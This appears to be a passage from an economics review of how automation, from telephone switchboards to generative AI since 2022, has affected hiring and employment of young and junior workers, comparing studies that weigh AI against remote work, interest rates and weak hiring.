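Young women who reached working age after the switch fared better. Operator jobs for women aged 16 to 25 fell by an amount equal to 0.66% of that age group, but the estimated effect on the group's employment rate was a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. A fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs is therefore unlikely, but the data don't quite rule it out.

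The share of employed young women working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Teenagers and 20-year-olds moved mainly into restaurants, and the typical pay of the occupations they worked in fell by about 2%.

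### What decides who bears the loss

In both Germany and the United States, there were fewer openings for beginners in the work that machines took over, but most beginners seem to have found jobs elsewhere. The two countries differed more in what happened to workers already in those jobs. German factory workers often moved to new tasks at the same plant, whereas many American operators had to leave the occupation.

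Speed is one likely reason. In the average German region, robots eliminated about eight manufacturing jobs per 1,000 workers over 20 years, a loss slow enough for retirements to absorb easily. A telephone company losing 40% of its operators a year could have cut their number by nearly four fifths in three years by not replacing those who left, but it needed people at the switchboard until the day of the changeover and far fewer immediately afterwards. High turnover also did little to help the older women who had made a career of the job, because most of the people leaving were other operators.

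AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work fully across the country, and *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why. A gradual national decline can therefore consist of sudden local ones, which are what existing workers experience. In Levy Yeyati's model in *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up, and rapid automation makes this worse because too many people need help at the same time.

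The role of job protection is less clear. By making dismissal expensive, it should protect incumbents to the detriment of beginners, but Dauth and colleagues found only half of this pattern when they compared German regions with stronger and weaker unions. Robots increased the number of incumbents who stayed at their plant by twice as much where unions were strong. But entrants' estimated losses in manufacturing were also smaller there, at 0.13% of 1994 employment per extra robot per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.42% where unions were weak.

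Strong unions may have preserved factory jobs for both incumbents and entrants, but the estimates for entrants are very imprecise, and regions with strong unions may differ from others in other ways. American data since 1980 fit the expected trade-off better. Young workers' pay and employment fell further relative to older workers' where more of the workers exposed to automation belonged to unions. Strict dismissal law is not enough to keep incumbents in their jobs either. Dutch law protects permanent employees strongly, but incumbents still left automating firms more often.

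Beginners' losses depend heavily on whether other employers are recruiting. In Germany, services were growing as factories took on fewer young people. In the United States, offices and restaurants were growing as telephone exchanges hired fewer young operators. The young women who would have become operators also had options that Black women lacked, because AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940 and many other employers discriminated too.

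Some cities automated their telephone exchanges during the Great Depression, when few other employers were hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities with the deepest slumps, and that the effect grew with the severity of the slump. It also fell in cities dominated by manufacturing, where most jobs went to men.

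## Generative AI and junior hiring since 2022: what the employment records show

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of young Americans in jobs where generative AI can do the most work has fallen relative to the number in other jobs. Most of the evidence points to less hiring rather than more dismissals, but how much of the fall AI caused is much less certain. Researchers usually compare occupations by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. It doesn't measure how much workers use AI.

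### How AI can help juniors and still reduce demand for them

Experiments generally find that generative AI helps inexperienced workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, for example, found that an AI assistant made customer-support staff about 14% more productive on average, and that novices gained the most. Although this should make juniors more attractive to employers, Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model to explain why demand for them can still fall. They call a technology *seniority-biased* if it lowers demand for juniors relative to seniors.

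In the model, a firm's tasks range from simple to complex. Juniors do the simpler ones and seniors do the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks and makes people more productive at the others, with larger gains for juniors. This changes the number of juniors the firm needs in three ways:

- *Displacement*: AI does some of the tasks that juniors used to do.
- *Productivity*: each junior gets through more of the remaining tasks, so the same amount of work usually needs fewer juniors.
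- *Reallocation*: juniors become productive enough to take over some of the seniors' tasks.

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks and needs one person for each, with juniors doing 60 and seniors 40. AI takes over 15 of the junior tasks and makes juniors 25% more productive at the rest. The juniors then take over five of the seniors' tasks.

| | Juniors needed | Seniors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 |
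| AI takes over 15 junior tasks | 45 | 40 |
| Juniors become 25% more productive | 36 | 40 |
| Juniors take over five senior tasks | 40 | 35 |
| The firm then sells a seventh more | 46 | 40 |

Each junior now produces more, but the firm needs a third fewer of them unless its sales grow. The last row goes beyond the model, which holds the firm's output fixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention output growth as one possible reason senior employment did not fall in their data.

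The example also assumes that the firm needs a fixed mix of tasks. If it can do more of the tasks that have become cheaper and less of the others, higher productivity may increase the demand for juniors. For the tasks that juniors keep, the model gives:

juniors needed after AI ÷ juniors needed before = (unit cost after ÷ unit cost before)^σ × (1 + g)^(σ − 1)

Here *g* is the juniors' productivity gain and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. Suppose juniors become 25% more productive and the firm's unit cost falls by 10%. The firm then needs 15% fewer juniors for these tasks if σ is 0.5, meaning tasks are hard to substitute, but 14% more if σ is 3.

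Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in 355,013 job adverts from 1,000 firms, using a language model to identify the tasks in each advert. After ChatGPT's release, the tasks most exposed to AI became rarer in junior adverts at firms that had adopted generative AI, compared with other firms. Senior adverts showed no such change. The estimated difference between the most and least exposed tasks is 15 to 17 percentage points, but only marginally significant.

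Tasks that had mostly appeared in senior adverts did not become more common in junior ones, so the adverts give no support to reallocation, the one effect that would reliably create junior jobs. They give some support to displacement, but they are an imperfect guide to the work itself, because an employer can stop mentioning a task that juniors still do.

### Junior employment at firms that adopted AI

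Few records show which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger searched nearly 200 million job adverts to find roles that involved building generative AI into a firm's own work, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one advert for such a role by March 2025. By this measure, 10,433 of their 281,111 firms were adopters. The adopters had an average of 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other firms, and accounted for 16% of the jobs in the data.

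Junior employment, meaning the two lowest of seven job levels, followed similar paths at firms that adopted generative AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm also gives a fall of about 9%, so a general drop in a firm's business can't explain the result unless it affected juniors more. Junior jobs also fell more in occupations highly exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones.

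Adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than expected from the comparison with other firms, and about 1.1 fewer juniors left their jobs. The net loss of 2.9 per quarter adds up to 17 people over six quarters, or about 8% of the roughly 226 juniors at the average adopter, which is close to the main estimate.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in junior hiring at firms that adopted generative AI as about 80%, but they appear to compare it with the average for all firms, which was 5.06 junior hires per quarter. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so a drop of four is closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

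The main comparison also counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it posted its first AI advert in 2025. Only about 30 firms a month posted one before 2023, so the great majority of adopters had not yet posted one when their junior employment began to fall.

A separate analysis measures time from each firm's first AI advert. Junior employment did not change unusually in the eight quarters before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This timing links the fall more closely to adoption, although only firms that adopted by early 2023 could be followed for eight quarters. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganising in other ways that reduce its need for juniors.

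### Cutting hiring in anticipation of automation

Junior employment at adopters began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for jobs they expected to automate later. In their model, a firm that expects to dismiss people next year counts part of that cost when it hires today:

cost of a recruit = wage + hiring cost + β × dismissal cost

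β is what a dollar next year is worth today. Suppose the wage is $50,000, hiring costs $5,000, dismissal costs $10,000 and β is 0.95. A recruit must bring in $55,000 this year if the firm expects no dismissals, but $64,500 if it does. Someone who would bring in $60,000 gets the job only if the firm expects no dismissals.

The effect is small where dismissing workers costs little, as it often does for American beginners. A firm could also hire juniors now and, once the software arrives, stop replacing those who leave. But recruiting and training costs would still discourage it from hiring for a job that may soon disappear.

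Some evidence fits this explanation. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors began to rise steeply in late 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI.

They acknowledge that their data cannot test the explanation directly, since résumés and adverts do not record what managers expected. Their analysis of adoption dates gives it only limited support. Junior employment did not fall before a firm's first AI advert, but it should have if firms had cut hiring well before they began to integrate AI. Firms may, however, have formed their expectations at about the time they started recruiting AI specialists.

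Surveys can ask about expectations. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany report answers from managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, collected mostly between June and August 2026. Most expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. Among the rest, far more expected a decrease than an increase:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
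|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced people. The managers instead expected to hire fewer people at both levels, especially beginners. The percentages are shares of firms rather than jobs, so large increases at a few firms could offset small cuts at many.

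The survey also included an experiment in which managers imagined that their firm had a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. A random half were told that the work consisted of standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, while the others were told that it required judgement and knowledge of the context, as in preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner averaged about 3.2 for the standardised tasks and about half a point less for the complex ones. Since both groups were considering entry-level work, the difference came from the tasks, which supports displacement as a reason for hiring fewer juniors.

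Weak business also seems to affect what managers expect from AI. Where revenue had fallen and managers expected it to fall further, 42% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 29% at firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily rising. Struggling firms may have more reason to use AI to save money, or their managers may be blaming AI for some cuts that poor sales would have caused anyway.

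### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records let researchers follow young workers without knowing which firms adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed full-time employment at the same American firms until June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by about 4%.

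The pattern was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in the exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 890 in June 2026. If their number had grown as it did in the less exposed occupations, there would have been 1,100:

890 ÷ 1,100 = 0.81

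Employment was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. That does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared, because almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The exposed occupations had employed 57% of workers in this age group, so the two changes nearly cancelled out:

57% × (−11%) + 43% × 10% ≈ −2%

Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew. Older workers showed no comparable gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. For young workers, the same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025, and the gap widened by four points in less than a year.

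Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages and at all levels of exposure to AI. Young workers' separation rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure, so more departures cannot explain the employment gap between the two groups. Their hiring rates for young workers diverged after 2022.

The evidence on layoffs is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims (Hyman and colleagues, 2026) that found suggestive evidence that university-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI were more likely to be laid off. In the government records that Meng and Chen used, the relative importance of hiring and separations depends on whether the count includes jobs lasting less than a quarter.

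Firms don't seem to have responded by paying young workers less. Base pay followed similar trends in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI, and starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

### Automating work and assisting with it

Exposure measures don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker's effort and AI that makes it more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by occupational task. The index classes a conversation as automating if the user largely hands the task over, and as complementary if the user works with Claude to learn, check or improve something.

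Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the largest share of automating use, but in those with the largest share of complementary use, it grew as fast as almost anywhere. The economists then compared the effects of automating, complementary and total use together. An occupation with one standard deviation more automating use had about 10 percentage points lower employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds and about 4 points lower among 26-to-30-year-olds. For workers over 40, there was no clear relationship.

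Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but one standard deviation more of it was associated with employment growth about 2 points higher among people aged 41 to 49. Later releases of the index gave similar results. This difference between the two kinds of use is more informative than a general link between exposure and employment, because there is no obvious reason an unrelated slump in office work would affect jobs differently depending on the kind of use.

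Using the same index, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that automation made up 52% of classified use in occupations with mostly junior staff and 40% in those with mostly senior staff. The two findings are not independent, since both rely on Anthropic's classification of conversations with a single model. The index also matches conversations to tasks rather than to users' jobs, so a request to write code counts towards programming even if it comes from a marketing manager.

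### How firm the payroll results are

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early signs and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They give three main reasons for caution.

Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already moving apart before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, because office work held up better in the pandemic. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. The pandemic gain had already disappeared by November 2022, so a simple return to normal should have stopped there, but a slower change that began before ChatGPT could have continued.

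The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. University graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduate jobs with non-graduate ones. When the economists controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9. In a sample of firms present since 2021, it shrank from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically different from zero.

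The smaller estimates, which control for education, may be closer to the truth if something else has reduced demand for young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, it should affect graduate jobs most, and controlling for education would hide part of its effect. The economists therefore treat the smaller and larger estimates as a range. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers had degrees, they also found a gap between the more and less exposed ones, so education can't easily explain all of it.

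The gap is also much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

| Sector | Gap in the payroll data, 2022–24 | Gap in the national survey, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
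| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, the sectors behind much of the concern about graduate jobs. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The payroll result is therefore more reliable for the first group of sectors than for the economy as a whole. Even in those sectors, young people who no longer find work at firms in the payroll sample may be finding it at firms outside the sample, such as start-ups.

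The gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for remote work or interest rates, though other researchers disagree about how much those two factors matter. Estimates that compare occupations within the same firm point in the same direction but are less precise and more sensitive to how the economists processed the data.

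### Government records in the United States and elsewhere

Records that cover nearly all employers avoid the problem of unrepresentative payroll samples. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker used such records to follow workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, adjusted employment for this age group fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped immediately and stayed lower. Their employment remained stable in less exposed industries.

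The rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, mostly because the workforce was smaller. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 400 a quarter, a rate of 40%. If it later employs 880 and hires 352, the rate is still 40%, but it hires 48 fewer young people each quarter.

Tucker's results cover whole industries, so the figures for an exposed industry include cleaners and drivers as well as analysts. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it does in data on occupations. Higher exposure was associated with fewer young recruits in most sectors, not only in technology.

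Some of Tucker's estimates suggest that trends in hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. But when ChatGPT appeared, hiring to replace young workers who had left dropped abruptly relative to hiring to replace older workers in the same industries. The size of the overall fall in young workers' relative employment in exposed industries is less unusual, because Meng and Chen found similar falls around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

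France's central bank reported in October 2026 that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers in Sweden also shifted away from young workers in exposed jobs, but in Denmark AI adoption had no detectable effect on earnings or hours.

### What software adverts ask for

Software development is the obvious place to look for an early effect, because AI could soon write and correct the kind of code that firms give to beginners. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compared American adverts for software developers in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Junior adverts, defined as those requiring three years' experience or less, fell by about 14% relative to senior ones, and the fall was larger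 at big firms. AI could do less of the work of junior mechanical engineers, and adverts for them showed no clear change relative to senior ones.

Employers also raised the average experience they required, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Almost all of the increase came from higher requirements for the same job titles rather than a shift towards more senior ones. Beginners would therefore have qualified for fewer of the posts advertised under a title such as "software engineer".

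AI skills did not seem to protect beginners. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the monthly number of junior software adverts listing AI or machine learning skills fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while the number of senior adverts listing them fell by only about 9%.

Westby and colleagues also report that the remaining junior adverts put more weight on communication and problem solving. This evidence is weaker because they compared each skill with a straight-line forecast from a single year of data. One of these forecasts was that no junior adverts would ask for interpersonal communication by November 2023.

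Cyclical upgrading would also raise experience requirements. Modestino's earlier work found that employers ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful, and demand for software developers was cooling in 2022 and 2023 after a hiring boom. The comparison with mechanical engineers doesn't rule out this explanation, because a slump confined to software would not have affected them either. But junior posts for software developers also declined more than those in other computing and mathematical occupations. This is better evidence of an effect from AI, because many of those occupations went through the same boom and slowdown.

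Data from a wider range of countries are less clear. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues (2026), who found that adverts for exposed occupations fell relative to other adverts after ChatGPT's release. The decline was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones.

By contrast, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, by Baird and colleagues, found that software firms that adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers and recruited fewer experienced ones from outside. Reallocation would produce this pattern if the assistant lets juniors do work that used to require experience. The pattern also fits the finding that young workers' employment holds up better where AI complements people. Copilot began as a tool that suggested code to a programmer, so the result may not apply to newer tools that complete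 whole programming tasks themselves.

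## Other explanations for the fall since 2022: remote work, interest rates and slow hiring

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many office staff had recently settled into working partly from home, central banks were raising interest rates steeply, and the post-pandemic hiring boom was ending. Each of these changes could reduce junior hiring even without AI.

### Remote work

Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and tend to learn more slowly. These problems reduce a junior's value to a firm much more than a senior's. In the earlier example, a junior was worth $52,000 to the firm and a senior $133,000. Suppose remote work cuts the yearly promotion rate from 0.25 to 0.20, and extra supervision raises the yearly loss on a junior from $10,000 to $15,000. The junior's value then falls by 44%, to $29,000, while the senior's stays the same.

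Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains much of what other economists have attributed to AI. They use records of hires and job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, and define juniors as people hired into the two lowest of seven job levels. In all four countries, juniors' share of new hires began to drop in late 2022 and ended up 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. These countries have different labour laws and immigration rules, so a shared cause seems likely.

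Remote work and AI could both help explain the fall, and they affect largely the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its job adverts in 2021–22 that offered at least some remote work. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by remote work and AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

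This overlap can cause *omitted-variable bias*. If researchers leave out something that affects the outcome and is correlated with the factor they are studying, they attribute some of its effect to that factor. Suppose AI had no effect on junior hiring, but each extra unit of remote-work exposure lowered juniors' share of hires by 2 points. Suppose also that occupations with one more unit of AI exposure typically had 0.7 more units of remote-work exposure. A researcher who looked only at AI would find that each unit of it lowered juniors' share by 1.4 points. In general:

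estimate for AI alone = effect of AI + (effect of remote work × rise in remote-work exposure per unit of AI exposure)

The usual remedy is to estimate both effects together, which amounts to comparing occupations that have similar remote-work exposure but different AI exposure.

When Lambert and Schindler examined each factor separately, the two looked equally important. By 2025, juniors' share of hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations with exposure to either factor one standard deviation above average than in those one standard deviation below. When they estimated the two effects together, most of the AI effect disappeared. The table shows the average change in juniors' share of hires in 2023–25, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

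| | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, comparing occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, comparing occupations within states | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, comparing firms' occupation groups | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, comparing firms' occupation groups | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The formula closely reproduces these results. If remote-work exposure rises by 0.65 units for each unit of AI exposure, the first estimate for AI alone should be −0.41 + (0.65 × −1.42), or about −1.3.

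When two factors overlap this much, the effect of one may be wrongly attributed to the other. Lambert and Schindler therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out one major occupational group at a time, and the remote-work effect remained in every case. They also simulated what would happen if AI were the true cause but their measure of it was very noisy, and found that remote work would rarely have appeared to be the cause. An unmeasured third factor is harder to rule out. They calculate that one explaining 4% to 8% of the remaining variation in both remote-work exposure and junior hiring could account for the remote-work result.

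Lambert and Schindler also looked at which firms had actually offered remote work. Among firms with similar exposure to both factors, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later reduced juniors' share of hires by about one percentage point more than those that had not. They had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI, so they couldn't compare the two kinds of adoption directly.

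### Why the payroll data give a different answer

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own analysis, and it made little difference. Controlling for remote work reduced the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations from 17.9 percentage points to 15.2. Controlling for remote work, interest rates and education together reduced the gap to 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant, but education accounted for most of that reduction.

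Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measure the share of new hires who are junior. If a firm hires 50 juniors and 50 seniors one year and 50 juniors and 75 seniors the next, juniors' share falls from 50% to 40% even though the firm hired the same number of them. Senior hiring did rise in Lambert and Schindler's data, by 5% to 21% depending on the country, but junior hiring also fell by 12% to 26%.

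This difference in outcomes doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, using juniors' share of hires as the outcome. AI exposure still predicted a fall in that share after they allowed for remote work. They suspect the results differ because the data do. Their data come from American firms that use one payroll company, while Lambert and Schindler's come from online résumés in four countries. The definition of a junior may also matter, because one study uses age and the other job level.

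To separate the effects of AI and remote work, the most useful jobs to study are those with high exposure to one and low exposure to the other. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, for example, mostly work on site, but AI could do much of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among occupations that are hard to do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, a pattern that remote work can't readily explain.

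Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, some of the fall that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work could come from AI. They say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

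### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms postpone projects and need fewer recruits. They also make future profits worth less today, which discourages hiring beginners most because they take longer to become profitable.

The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. According to a review by Brookings, an American research institute, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job adverts fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began before ChatGPT. They argue that its timing fits rising interest rates better. Frank and colleagues reached similar results.

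Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past interest-rate changes. Controlling for it barely changed their estimate, from 17.9 points to 17.8. Occupations exposed to AI were, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. However, the measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms and other office employers. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

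The effects of timing are easier to test in Sweden, where the central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used this gap to study 4.6 million adverts on the country's largest recruitment site. After the first rate rise, adverts in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to the rest. After ChatGPT's release they fell by a further 6%, but this second fall was not statistically significant.

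The timing depends on how the economists measure AI exposure, though. When they used the measure common in American studies instead of their own, the clear relative fall came after ChatGPT and not after the rate rise. The additional fall after ChatGPT was about 21% in occupations that people can't do from home and close to zero in those suited to remote work, the opposite of what one would expect if remote work were the cause.

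Employment inside Swedish firms did not follow the same pattern as job adverts. Lodefalk and colleagues used tax records to compare more and less exposed occupations at the same employer in the same month, so a firm-wide hiring freeze could not produce the result. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to the others, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%. That rise may only continue an earlier trend.

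Among 22-to-25-year-olds, the gap was close to zero until the end of 2023. It reached 2.9% in early 2024 and almost doubled within a year. By then, the Riksbank had been cutting rates for months. Interest rates affect employment with a delay, so they could still have contributed, but the gap's late start fits the spread of AI tools better.

The speed of this decline is uncertain because the source for people's occupations ends in 2023. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that this gap exaggerates the drop in the raw figures from 2024. The gap would distort the 5.5% estimate if it removed more young people from the records of exposed occupations than from those of other occupations.

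### Sweden's seniority rules

Sweden's last-in-first-out rule may be another reason for the difference between age groups. If an employer needs a tenth fewer payroll administrators, for reasons unrelated to beginners, it generally has to dismiss the newest ones first, and most of them are young. Employment then falls among the young and holds up among people over 50. Comparing occupations within the same employer doesn't remove this effect, because the fall in demand is limited to one occupation.

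However, dismissals seem to account for only a small part of the decline. In a ProMarket article, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report that the fall among 22-to-25-year-olds came mainly from reduced hiring, with a change in separations only about a quarter as large. But the law may also have encouraged employers to cut hiring, because it limits their choice of whom to dismiss. The Swedish results therefore support the claim that employers needed fewer people in exposed occupations more strongly than the claim that AI had replaced beginners' work in particular.

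Kauhanen and Rouvinen used a very similar method in Finland and found no comparable decline in young workers' employment. When Lodefalk and colleagues adjusted their Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, the Swedish decline barely changed. Finland also had ChatGPT, remote work and higher interest rates, so none of the three is enough to reduce young workers' employment everywhere.

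The causes may also have changed over time. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues add controls, the decline in the payroll data is not notable until 2024. The institute considers other causes plausible for the fall around 2022 and AI more plausible by 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. The Swedish employment figures fit this timing. Hosseini and Lichtinger's résumé data and Tucker's government records fit it less well, because both show junior hiring falling soon after ChatGPT's release.

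### A market with little hiring and few layoffs

According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management attributes young people's difficulties to a general lack of hiring. Since 2022, American employers have hired less but have also lost fewer workers. This protects people who already have jobs but makes it harder for others to find one. It also keeps hiring low, because employers have fewer jobs to fill when fewer workers leave.

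A slump of this kind can look like an effect of AI even if every employer cuts hiring by the same proportion. Suppose an office and a chain of shops each employ 100 people of every age from 22 to 25, and nobody leaves. The office hires at 22, after university, and the shops hire at 18. Both then cut hiring by 30% for two years. The office now has 70 people aged 22, 70 aged 23 and 100 at each of the two older ages, so its staff aged 22 to 25 have fallen by 15%, from 400 to 340. The shops still have 400 in that age group, because they hired all of them before the slump.

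AI-exposed jobs more often require a degree, so they resemble the office in this example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could explain part of their result, but they found a similar gap in occupations that don't usually require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the starting age should matter less.

The slump has also been uneven. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) compares American workers of all ages by their occupation's exposure to AI and by how often employers in their field asked for AI skills. Since tools like ChatGPT arrived, the chance of an unemployed person finding a job has fallen most for workers who score high on both measures. The risk of losing a job has changed about as much for this group as for other workers. Openings per job seeker have largely returned to their pre-pandemic level for workers with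 little exposure, but not for those who score high on both.

These results suggest that hiring weakened more in AI-exposed work than it would have in a uniform slump, but they don't show that AI had already taken over the work. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may be hiring and dismissing fewer people because they are uncertain about the economy and about what AI will be able to do. Firms in Bloom's model wait for the same reason. If they are right, AI could reduce hiring before it does anyone's job. Ahn and Carollo also see signs that job-finding has recently begun to recover among the most affected workers, which would fit a decline in uncertainty.

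Employers' own explanations for hiring freezes are weak evidence. Brookings notes that executives can announce a freeze with more pride if they credit AI than if they admit they hired too many people after the pandemic.

### The same losses in earlier slumps

Meng and Chen found that young workers in the most AI-exposed fifth of American industries lost about as much ground around two earlier recessions as they have recently. The table shows changes in employment in log points, where −0.10 is a fall of about 10%. Young workers are aged 22 to 24 and older workers 35 to 44.

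| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Relative loss of the young | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The last row shows how much worse young workers did in exposed industries than in others, minus the same difference for older workers. In the recent period, the change in young workers' employment was 0.225 lower in exposed industries than in others. For older workers the difference was 0.047, which leaves 0.178.

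Losses of this size can therefore happen without AI, and a slump in office work could cause them again. Meng and Chen also randomly reassigned AI exposure among industries within the same broad sector, and the recent result was not especially unusual compared with the results this produced. So something that affected whole sectors could have caused it.

But the recent period differs from the earlier ones because the economy was growing. In 30 overlapping periods outside the 2007–09 recession, the relative change for young workers mostly lay between −0.084 and +0.083, so −0.178 is far outside that range. In both earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas recently their employment appears to have grown slightly. Any explanation based on a slump therefore has to account for why the loss was as large as in a recession and why it fell almost entirely on young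 workers.

### Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots

If AI is replacing beginners, their employment should fall most where employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and employment. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and office clerks.

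Early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark as it did in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not, and changes in who was hired and who left did not differ between the two groups either. This was true even where the employer also provided its own chatbot and training. Danish employers can hire and dismiss workers about as cheaply as American ones, so strict employment law is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

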